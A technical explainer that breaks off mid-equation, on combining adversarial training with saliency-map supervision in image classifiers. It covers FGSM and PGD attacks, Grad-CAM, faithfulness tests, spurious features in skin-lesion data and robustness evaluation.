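# Combining adversarial training with supervision of saliency maps in image classifiers

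## What are adversarial training, saliency maps and explanation-guided learning?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a deep neural network, that assigns a picture a probability for each label on a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's millions of numerical weights until it gives the right labels to a large set of example images. Adversarial training and explanation-guided learning are two changes to this procedure. In adversarial training, the network is trained on images that an algorithm has slightly altered to make it misclassify them. Explanation-guided learning uses a saliency map, which scores how much each pixel or region contributed to the network's output. It adds a penalty on this map during training to make the network rely on chosen parts of the picture.

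Skin cancer detection shows why good test results may not be enough. Many researchers train classifiers to tell malignant lesions from benign ones using the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) public archive of skin photographs. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from this archive. Coloured elliptical patches, which are colour calibration charts, appeared in 8,973 of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. Among the images without a patch, about one in five was malignant. A network that responds to the patches will therefore fit the training labels better, although the patches have nothing to do with cancer. When Nauta and colleagues pasted patches into photographs of malignant lesions, a standard network misdiagnosed significantly more of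 them.

Accuracy, robustness and being "right for the right reasons" are different properties. Accuracy is the share of ordinary test images the classifier labels correctly. Robustness, in the sense relevant to adversarial training, is how well it keeps labelling images correctly when somebody changes them slightly. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, calls a model "right for the right reasons" when the rules it has learned generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. A classifier that relies on the coloured patches can be accurate, because test images from the same archive contain the same patches. It may even be robust, since small changes to the pixels will not erase a large, brightly coloured disc, but its reasons are still wrong. A classifier that used only the lesion would have the right reasons but could still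 fail after a tiny change to the lesion's pixels.

In the literature, a core feature is one that determines the label, as a bird's shape determines its species, while a spurious feature goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it, like the water behind the bird or the patch beside the lesion. Networks come to depend on spurious features because of their training data. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), patches blended into melanoma images changed the output most in networks trained on patch-contaminated data and had little effect in networks trained on patch-free skin images.

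Patches are one of many examples. *CAMEO* (2026) points out that clinicians place rulers beside lesions that worry them, so rulers correlate with malignancy. Dermatologists also mark lesions for biopsy in blue or purple ink, and *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that adding such marks to pictures of plain skin raised a model's predicted probability of malignancy.

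### Adversarial training

Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the weights that make the average loss on unaltered images as small as possible. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is near zero when the network is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. With $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label, $\theta$ for the weights, $f_\theta(x)$ for the output probabilities and $\ell$ for the loss, standard training solves

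$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)\,\big].$$

This expression puts no condition on images close to the training images, and networks are surprisingly fragile on those images. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by altering its pixels by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

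"Slightly" needs a measure. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes, one number for each colour value in the image. The L-infinity norm of $\delta$ is its largest single entry, ignoring sign. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest norm an attacker's perturbation may have. If colour values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), an L-infinity budget of 0.02 lets the attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to 0.02. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the limit is about 5 levels, and a value of 120 may become anything from 115 to 125.

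A robustness figure is close to meaningless without its norm and budget, because together they determine which changes to an image are allowed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. If all of them move by 0.02, the L-infinity norm of the change is 0.02 and the L2 norm is about 7.8. If instead one value goes from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same, both norms equal 1, so an L2 budget of 7.8 allows this change but an L-infinity budget of 0.02 does not.

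Why should changes of five grey levels matter at all? Goodfellow and colleagues gave an explanation that starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by $\epsilon$, and lowers every value with a negative weight by $\epsilon$, shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ the average size of a weight. With 150,528 values and a budget of 0.02 that comes to about 3,000 times the average weight. Each change is tiny, but they all push the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and turned it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

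$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big).$$

The symbol $\nabla_x$ stands for the gradient with respect to the image, which measures how fast the loss rises as each colour value rises. FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient value and moves every colour value with a nonzero gradient by the full budget. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes an L2 counterpart that divides the gradient by its L2 norm, so the pixels with the steepest gradients change most.

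Adversarial training puts such attacks inside the training procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses, a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum looks for the permitted change that hurts the current network most. The outer minimum looks for weights that keep the loss low even then. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which amounts to FGSM in many small steps:

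$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x^t),y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. One training step on one image goes as follows.

1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the image.
2. Holding the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
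3. Move each value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and apply the projection.
4. Repeat the previous two operations a set number of times. The result is the adversarial example.
5. Now hold the image fixed, compute the gradient of the loss on the adversarial example with respect to the weights, and change the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 levels out of 255 and seven steps of 2 levels. Suppose a colour value is originally 100, so the attack can move it anywhere from 92 to 108, and the random start is 97. If the loss keeps rising with brightness, the first five steps raise the value to 107. The sixth would raise it to 109, so the projection sets it back to 108, where it stays after the seventh. The next time this image comes up, the attack starts again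 from a new random point, against weights that have changed. Each update needs seven extra forward and backward passes through the network, which is why adversarial training is slow.

The last operation updates the weights as if the adversarial example were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this makes progress on the min-max problem when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments. They also checked whether PGD tends to miss much worse perturbations by starting it from 100,000 random points for each of five example images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD comes near the worst case that gradients can find, though it doesn't rule out worse perturbations.

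Random noise is a poor substitute for the inner attack, because random changes mostly cancel out. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, a network with standard training misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on images with random noise of the same size reduced the error only to 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. However, Mądry and colleagues found that when FGSM training uses large budgets, the network adapts to the narrow set of examples FGSM produces and has no resistance to PGD.

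In their CIFAR-10 results, adversarial training also lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy), from 95.2% with standard training to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack (adversarial accuracy) was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The network and the budget were the same in all three cases, so adversarial accuracy depends on the attack used, and a weak attack makes a classifier seem more robust than it is.

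### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map uses the same kind of gradient as FGSM. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, also began with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no single weight per pixel. Close to a given image, however, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. Writing $S_c$ for the score of class $c$, their map gives the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ the value

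$$M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}}\left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{ij,\text{colour}}}\right|,$$

the largest gradient among its red, green and blue values. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. FGSM uses the gradient of the loss to decide which way to push each pixel, and the saliency map uses the gradient of the score to rank pixels by how much a push would matter.

Input gradients have two well-known faults as explanations. First, they look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the image. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) suggested that this is because the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person. Its method averages the maps of many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added. Second, the gradient can be zero for an important feature if the model's output has already levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution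 for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) therefore proposed Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual image. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the change in that pixel, so that the pixel scores add up to the total change in output.

Grad-CAM takes another route and works inside the network. A convolutional network passes the image through a series of layers, each of which produces a stack of activation maps. An activation map is a coarse grid that records how strongly some learned pattern, say a stripe or an ear, occurs at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are most closely tied to kinds of object and the grid still preserves location. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th activation map, $Z$ the number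 of positions in it, and $y^c$ the score for class $c$ before the network converts scores into probabilities. Grad-CAM first gives each map a weight, the average gradient of the class score over all its positions:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

It then adds up the activation maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

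$$L^c = \operatorname{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

If a layer had only two maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2 for the class "cat", the Grad-CAM score would be 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 at a position where the first map is 2 and the second is 1. The sum would be −0.6 where the first map is 0 and the second is 3. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative sums like this to 0 because those positions probably belong to other classes.

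Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In VGG, a common network, the last convolutional layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so for an image 224 pixels wide each position corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. But the maps depend strongly on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlights the cat for the class "cat" and the dog for the class "dog", whereas maps built from pixel gradients look nearly the same for both. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also contrasts noisy pixel maps with coarser, more class-specific ones.

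### Explanation-guided learning

People first used saliency maps to inspect a finished classifier. Finding a bright spot on the calibration patch reveals the fault but does not repair it. Explanation-guided learning makes the map part of the training objective. Let $\Phi_\theta(x)$ be the saliency map and $M(x)$ a guide map, a reference that marks which parts of the image should matter. Training then minimises

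$$\underbrace{\ell(f_\theta(x),\,y)}_{\text{classification loss}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{d\big(\Phi_\theta(x),\,M(x)\big)}_{\text{explanation loss}},$$

where $d$ measures the distance between the two maps, for instance the sum of absolute differences, and $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, state the objective in essentially this form.

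An invented example shows how the penalty works. A skin photograph has two regions, a lesion and a patch, and the guide map is 1 for the lesion and 0 for the patch. One set of weights gives a classification loss of 0.05 and saliency scores of 0.1 for the lesion and 0.9 for the patch, so its distance from the guide is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8. A second set gives a slightly higher classification loss of 0.10, but its scores are 0.8 and 0.2, so its distance is only 0.4. Standard training favours the first set, which relies mostly on the patch, because its classification loss is lower. Adding the distance multiplied by $\lambda = 0.5$ gives total losses of 0.95 and 0.30, so training now favours the second set, which relies mostly on the lesion.

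Many methods penalise only one side of the map. Ross used a mask $m$ with the value 1 on irrelevant pixels and 0 elsewhere, took the input gradient as the explanation, and added the penalty

$$\lambda\sum_i\Big(m_i\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k \log f_\theta(x)_k\Big)^2,$$

where $k$ runs over the classes. This pushes the gradient towards zero on the irrelevant pixels and leaves the others alone. Ross had a reason for not also demanding large gradients on the relevant pixels: when a classifier is confident, its gradients should be small there too, and nobody knows in advance how large they ought to be. An image without a mask adds nothing to the penalty, so annotators need not mark every image. (Conventions differ between papers. A 1 in the mask means "irrelevant" here and in Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, but in other work the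 guide map marks what is important.)

The method has practical drawbacks. If the saliency map is a gradient, training has to compute the gradient of a gradient, which Rieger and colleagues note more than doubles the memory needed. They avoided this by using contextual decomposition, an explanation method that follows the contribution of a group of pixels forward through the network. Someone also has to supply the guide. For the ISIC images, Rieger and colleagues wrote a program that split each photograph into segments and picked out those whose colour differed from typical skin. They then penalised any importance the network gave to those segments. This worked because the patches are easy to recognise. If the spurious feature varies from image to image, a person may have to mark it by hand, which Heo, Piratla and colleagues call laborious in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*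 (2023).

The approach assumes that the guide is right and that the saliency map reflects what the network does. Rieger and colleagues warn that a wrong or biased guide produces a wrong and biased model, but it is not always clear what the right guide would be. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where the leaf is context that may reasonably help to identify the insect. If the saliency map does not reflect what the network does, training can improve the map while the network continues to use the patch.

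### Why combine them

Adversarial training limits how much a classifier's output changes when the image changes slightly. Its min-max objective treats all pixels alike, whether they lie on the lesion or on the calibration patch, and has no term specifying which pixels the decision should depend on. An inner attack that can change each pixel by at most five grey levels cannot remove a bright patch. A network that relies on the patch can therefore keep a low loss even on its adversarial examples, so training does little to reduce that reliance.

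Explanation-guided learning constrains where the evidence lies in an image, but usually only for unaltered training images. Ghitu and colleagues point out that in a deep network, an imperceptible change to the irrelevant pixels can drastically alter the gradient, so a penalty that is small for a training image may be large for a nearly identical one. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents EGAT, a method that adds both adversarial and explanation constraints to the classification loss. The loss penalizes changes in the network's output or saliency map under attack, and separately penalizes saliency maps that depart from the guide.

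## How can one test which parts of an image a classifier relies on?

A classifier's saliency map can improve while the classifier still relies on the wrong evidence. To detect this, a researcher has to separate three claims. A map is plausible if it highlights what a person would expect, such as the lesion in a skin photograph. It is faithful if the pixels it highlights are the ones that drive the network's output. The network relies on core features if the lesion determines its answer and the patch beside it does not. This last claim is about the network, and it can be true or false whatever the map looks like.

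A saliency map can look plausible without showing what the classifier relies on. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, note that a heatmap may overlap a lesion because of the image's structure or preprocessing. One way to detect an unfaithful map is to replace the network's weights with random ones and check whether the map stays the same. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, randomised the final classifying layer and found that maps built from activations alone, without gradients, barely changed. Such a map may therefore cover a tumour about as well when the network's answers are random.

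A faithful map may also look wrong. If a network recognises ships by the water around them, for example, a faithful map highlights the water. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues encountered this in their experiments. So when a map misses the object, either the map or the network may be at fault, and the overlap between map and object does not show which.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

The usual tests of faithfulness delete part of the input and watch the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two such scores for text classifiers, and image researchers apply them with pixels in place of words. Write $p(x)$ for the probability that the network gives its predicted class on the whole image $x$, and $h$ for the highlighted pixels. Then

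$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus h), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(h),$$

where $x \setminus h$ is the image without the highlighted pixels and $p(h)$ is the probability when only those pixels remain. Suppose the network gives "heron" a probability of 0.90 on the full photograph, 0.30 once the highlighted pixels are gone, and 0.75 when it has only those pixels. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and higher is better, because removing the evidence ought to hurt. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, and here lower is better, because the evidence alone ought to be nearly enough. (Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.)

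The scores depend on how much of the image counts as highlighted. A map that marked every pixel would get a perfect sufficiency score of zero but explain nothing. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fixed the size of the selection, or averaged over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the input, and reported scores for random selections for comparison. Their results on film reviews show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. Attention weights, which a network uses internally to combine words, agreed better with the passages people had marked (0.417 on a measure of ranking quality) than LIME (0.280), which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs. But LIME had higher comprehensiveness, 0.187 against 0.129.

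Comprehensiveness also cannot exceed $p(x)$. However faithful its maps are, a network that gives its answers a probability of 0.60 can score at most 0.60, compared with 0.95 for a network that gives its answers a probability of 0.95. Part of any difference in comprehensiveness between two training methods may therefore reflect a difference in confidence.

Many image papers report whole curves from deletion or insertion tests. A deletion test removes pixels step by step, starting with the most salient, and records the class probability at each step. If the saliency map is faithful, the probability should drop early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most salient pixels first, so a larger area is better. Papers don't always use these names the same way. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) computes its "deletion" score by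 removing the least relevant pixels first, so a larger area is better.

All these tests share a known flaw. A photograph with black holes in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the class probability may fall because the holes are strange, whether or not the missing pixels carried the evidence. Poolpol and colleagues measured this effect by testing seven saliency methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. When they replaced removed patches with black, the areas under the deletion curves ran from 0.346 to 0.358, and a random ranking of patches scored 0.355, so the test barely separated any method from chance. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network's attention computation, so that no strange values entered it, the random ranking scored 0.512, Grad-CAM 0.336 and its variant HiResCAM 0.417. The evidence comes from one task and one network, with an accuracy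 of only 57%, and the leading two methods were too close to rank under any of the replacements. Still, the result under black masking is a serious reason for caution about relying on a single deletion score.

Some methods partly correct for the unfamiliar gaps that removing pixels leaves in an image. ROAR, a 2019 benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, also removes the top-ranked pixels from the training images and trains a new network on them. The new network has been trained on images with gaps, but Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) object in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that it is no longer the network that needed explaining. ROAD, a later method used in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, keeps the original network and fills each gap with a noisy estimate from the surrounding pixels. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates with two different ways of perturbing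 the image, because the results are sensitive to that choice.

Hsia and colleagues also showed how much the flaw can inflate scores. They wrapped a text classifier in a second program trained to recognise whether an input was an ordinary document, the highlighted words alone, or the document without those words. The wrapper passed on the classifier's answer for ordinary documents and otherwise gave whatever probability would raise the score. Comprehensiveness on film reviews rose from 0.18 to 0.89, while predictions on ordinary reviews stayed the same and explanations essentially the same. When the highlighted words were chosen at random, comprehensiveness rose from 0.01 to 0.65, whereas the best genuine method in the experiment scored 0.38 without the wrapper. Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, but a training method that shows the network many masked images also changes its behaviour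 on masked images, and its scores may improve for that reason alone.

Even a perfect faithfulness test would not show whether the parts a classifier relies on are relevant to the class. Imagine a bird classifier that relies only on the background and gives "heron" a probability of 0.95 on the full photograph, 0.10 with the water removed and 0.93 with the water alone. A map that highlights the water then has a comprehensiveness of 0.85 and a sufficiency of 0.02, much better than the first example, although the classifier does not use the bird. Insertion and deletion scores also do not measure whether a map separates one class from a similar one, as *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out. A map of the whole bird can score well without singling out the beak that distinguishes a heron from an egret.

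### Changing one region of the image

To find out whether a classifier relies on core features, researchers can leave saliency maps aside and change the image itself. They need to know where the object is. For a dataset called RIVAL10, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, paid workers to outline the objects in about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. They then added random noise to the object in one copy of each test image and to the background in another. With $a_{fg}$ for accuracy under foreground noise, $a_{bg}$ for accuracy under background noise and $\bar a$ for the mean of the two, relative foreground sensitivity is

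$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

The numerator is positive when noise on the object does more harm. The denominator is the largest gap possible for that mean, included because some networks tolerate noise of any kind much better than others. A network with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.85 has a mean of 0.90. Since no accuracy can exceed 1, the largest possible gap for that mean is 0.20, so the network's RFS is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. A network with accuracies of 0.55 and 0.45 has the same gap of 0.10, but its mean of 0.50 allows a gap as large as 1, so its RFS is only 0.1.

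Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the test to all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs. Outlining objects by hand on that scale would have cost too much. They took the five neurons of an adversarially trained network that best predicted each class, and asked workers whether the pattern each neuron responded to was part of the object. Of 5,000 pairs of class and neuron, the workers judged 4,370 to be core and 630 spurious. The places where the core neurons respond, slightly enlarged, form the core region of an image, and everything else counts as spurious. Relative core sensitivity then has the same form:

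$$\text{RCS} = \frac{\text{acc}^{(C)} - \text{acc}^{(S)}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1-\bar a)}.$$

Here $\text{acc}^{(C)}$ ("core accuracy") is the accuracy when noise covers everything outside the core, $\text{acc}^{(S)}$ ("spurious accuracy") is the accuracy when noise covers the core, and $\bar a$ is again their mean. Singla and colleagues' network with standard training had a core accuracy of 52.0% and a spurious accuracy of 12.1%, which gives an RCS of about 0.62. Accuracy on unaltered images is a poor guide to these figures. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 differed by 0.37 percentage points on that measure but by 9.23 points in core accuracy.

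Moayeri, Pope and colleagues also compared the noise test with saliency maps by measuring how well each network's Grad-CAM maps overlapped the outlined objects. The average overlap was similar across networks whose foreground sensitivity differed widely, so the maps alone would not have revealed the difference. Individual maps were still useful. When the researchers sorted images by how little saliency fell on the object, they found networks that used water and coasts to recognise ships.

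If accuracy falls in the noise test when noise is added to a region, the network probably uses that region. If accuracy does not fall, the network may still use the region, because noise that varies from pixel to pixel leaves broad features nearly intact. For example, a large blue area is still blue on average, so a network could continue to use it. The core regions in Singla and colleagues' dataset are also less certain than outlines drawn by hand, because they come from one network's neurons.

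Swapping the whole background avoids the first problem. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes and pastes the objects onto new backgrounds. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) describes the two most important versions. In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another image of the same class, so a dog might move from one lawn to another. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from an image of any class. The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions contain the same cut-out edges, so the gap separates the effect of a misleading background from that of clumsy pasting.

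The Waterbirds dataset, from Sagawa, Koh and colleagues' *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* (2020), builds the misleading background into the training data. Each image places a cut-out bird on a photograph of a land or water scene, and the classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background, and the rest are landbirds over water and waterbirds over land. The test set has equal numbers of matching and mismatched images.

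The two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the group it gets wrong most often. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% and 97% of the images in the two groups where bird and background match, and on 75% and 60% in the two where they don't. If the images are mixed as in training, with 47.5% in each matching group and 2.5% in each mismatched group, its average accuracy is 96%, but its worst-group accuracy is only 60%. The lower figure reveals a reliance on backgrounds that the average hides, but someone has to know about the spurious feature beforehand and label the groups. A classifier with excellent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds may still rely on a different spurious feature.

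### Altering a map without altering the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), aimed adversarial attacks at saliency maps instead of predictions. As Chen and colleagues recount, the resulting images kept their predicted label, but their maps were badly distorted. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), went further and produced maps of their own choosing. They searched for a nearby image $x'$ that makes

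$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi^{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

small, where $\Phi$ is the saliency map, $\Phi^{\text{target}}$ is any map the attacker likes, and $\gamma$ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. The geometry in the title is curvature. Picture all the images that receive a given class score as a surface. The gradient at each image points straight out of this surface, so where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the score alone and turns the gradient in a new direction.

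In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained the network without changing the images. They added a penalty on its saliency maps to the classification loss. In one version, the penalty moved the highlighted area to the border of the image, even on new images, and accuracy fell by only one or two percentage points. The objective has the same form as explanation-guided learning, but it guides the maps towards a useless region. If training can move a map away from the object without stopping the network from recognising it, training may also move a map onto the object while the network still relies on the background.

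A classifier can rely on a feature even if its gradient with respect to that feature is zero on every training image. Suppose a network's "benign" score for a skin photograph contains the term $3s^2 - 2s^3$, where $s$ is the strength of a calibration patch, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible). The gradient of this term is $6s - 6s^2$, which is zero at $s = 0$ and $s = 1$. If every training image has one of these two values, a penalty on the gradient of this term is zero throughout training, yet adding a patch raises the score by 1. In their 2023 work on perturbations, Heo and colleagues found a similar effect in a small trained network, whose gradient along an irrelevant feature was close to zero at all the training points although its decisions still varied with that feature.

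A method that trains on a saliency map cannot be validated with the same map, because better agreement with the guide shows only that training has reduced the penalty. A different saliency method gives a somewhat better test, though related methods may fail in the same ways. EGAT trains on Grad-CAM maps, and Chen and colleagues assess its explanations by comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These scores take the network's output into account, but a classifier that uses only the background can also score well on them. Noise tests, background swaps and worst-group accuracy are stronger evidence because they do not depend on a saliency map.

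### When to believe an adversarial accuracy

Adversarial accuracy needs similar care, since a weak attack inflates it. The usual cause is gradient masking, where a network is easy to fool but its gradients give the attack no useful direction. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before classifying. A tiny change to a pixel then almost never changes the output, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD can't use it to find adversarial examples. These examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by computing gradients as if the rounding were absent.

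Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on effects of this kind, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. They also listed symptoms that anybody can check:

- An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step.
- An attacker who can compute gradients should do at least as well as one who sees only the outputs.
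- Random search should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack has failed.
- Accuracy should fall towards zero as the budget grows. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey, so a classifier that still beats chance at that budget has merely defeated the attack.

These checks matter more than usual with saliency penalties, because many such penalties shrink the input gradient that FGSM and PGD follow. In the calibration patch example, the slope is zero at $s = 0$, so an attack that starts there does not move $s$, although a larger change in $s$ would alter the score.

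AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is now the common standard for such measurements. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all of them. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, so a badly tuned attack cannot make a defence look good. One of these replaces cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident, with a loss that does not change when all the class scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches of colour and uses no gradients, so masking gradients gives no protection against it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, they measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported,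 often by more than ten percentage points.

A defence may still have a weakness that none of these four fixed attacks exploits. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used such attacks to break thirteen published defences, although most of the inventors had also tried adaptive attacks. For a method claimed to give stable explanations, an adaptive attack must also target the explanation. An attack that only raises the classification loss may leave the map nearly unchanged by chance, so a fair test is that of Ghorbani and colleagues, in which the attacker keeps the label and distorts the map as much as the perturbation limit allows.

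## Why do adversarially trained classifiers have more readable saliency maps?

Adversarial training changes a network's saliency maps, although its objective contains no term for them. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel for networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The gradients looked like random speckle after standard training, but after adversarial training the large gradients followed edges in the image. The researchers had only rescaled the values and clipped the extremes, without the averaging used in SmoothGrad. Ross and Doshi-Velez had already seen something similar in networks trained with a penalty on the input gradient. Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned.

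Tsipras and colleagues also used PGD to follow the gradients far from the original ImageNet images, with an L2 budget of 40, compared with 1 during adversarial training. Images altered using an adversarially trained network often looked to people like members of another class, while those altered using a standard network looked like noisy copies of the originals. They suggest that people ignore changes as small as those in the training budget, so a network that learns to ignore them too will respond to images more as people do. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain which features the network gives up.

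### Features that a small change can flip

Tsipras and colleagues built a toy problem in which standard training favours features that an attacker can reverse. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also thousands of weak features, each equal to the label times a small number $\eta$, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If $\eta = 0.03$, each weak feature alone predicts the label barely better than chance. But averaging 10,000 of them reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average gives the right label about 99.9% of the time. Standard training therefore favours the weak features. When the label is +1, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, and the sign of their average is then right only about 0.1%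 of the time. The same attack moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the attacker's budget is at least $2\eta$, no classifier with a clean accuracy of 99% on this problem can have an adversarial accuracy above 19%.

Adversarial training puts a price on weak features. Consider a linear classifier with weights $w$, whose loss is an increasing function $g$ of $-y\,w\cdot x$. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, write its loss under the worst attack as

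$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} g\big(-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big) = g\big(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,w\cdot x\big),$$

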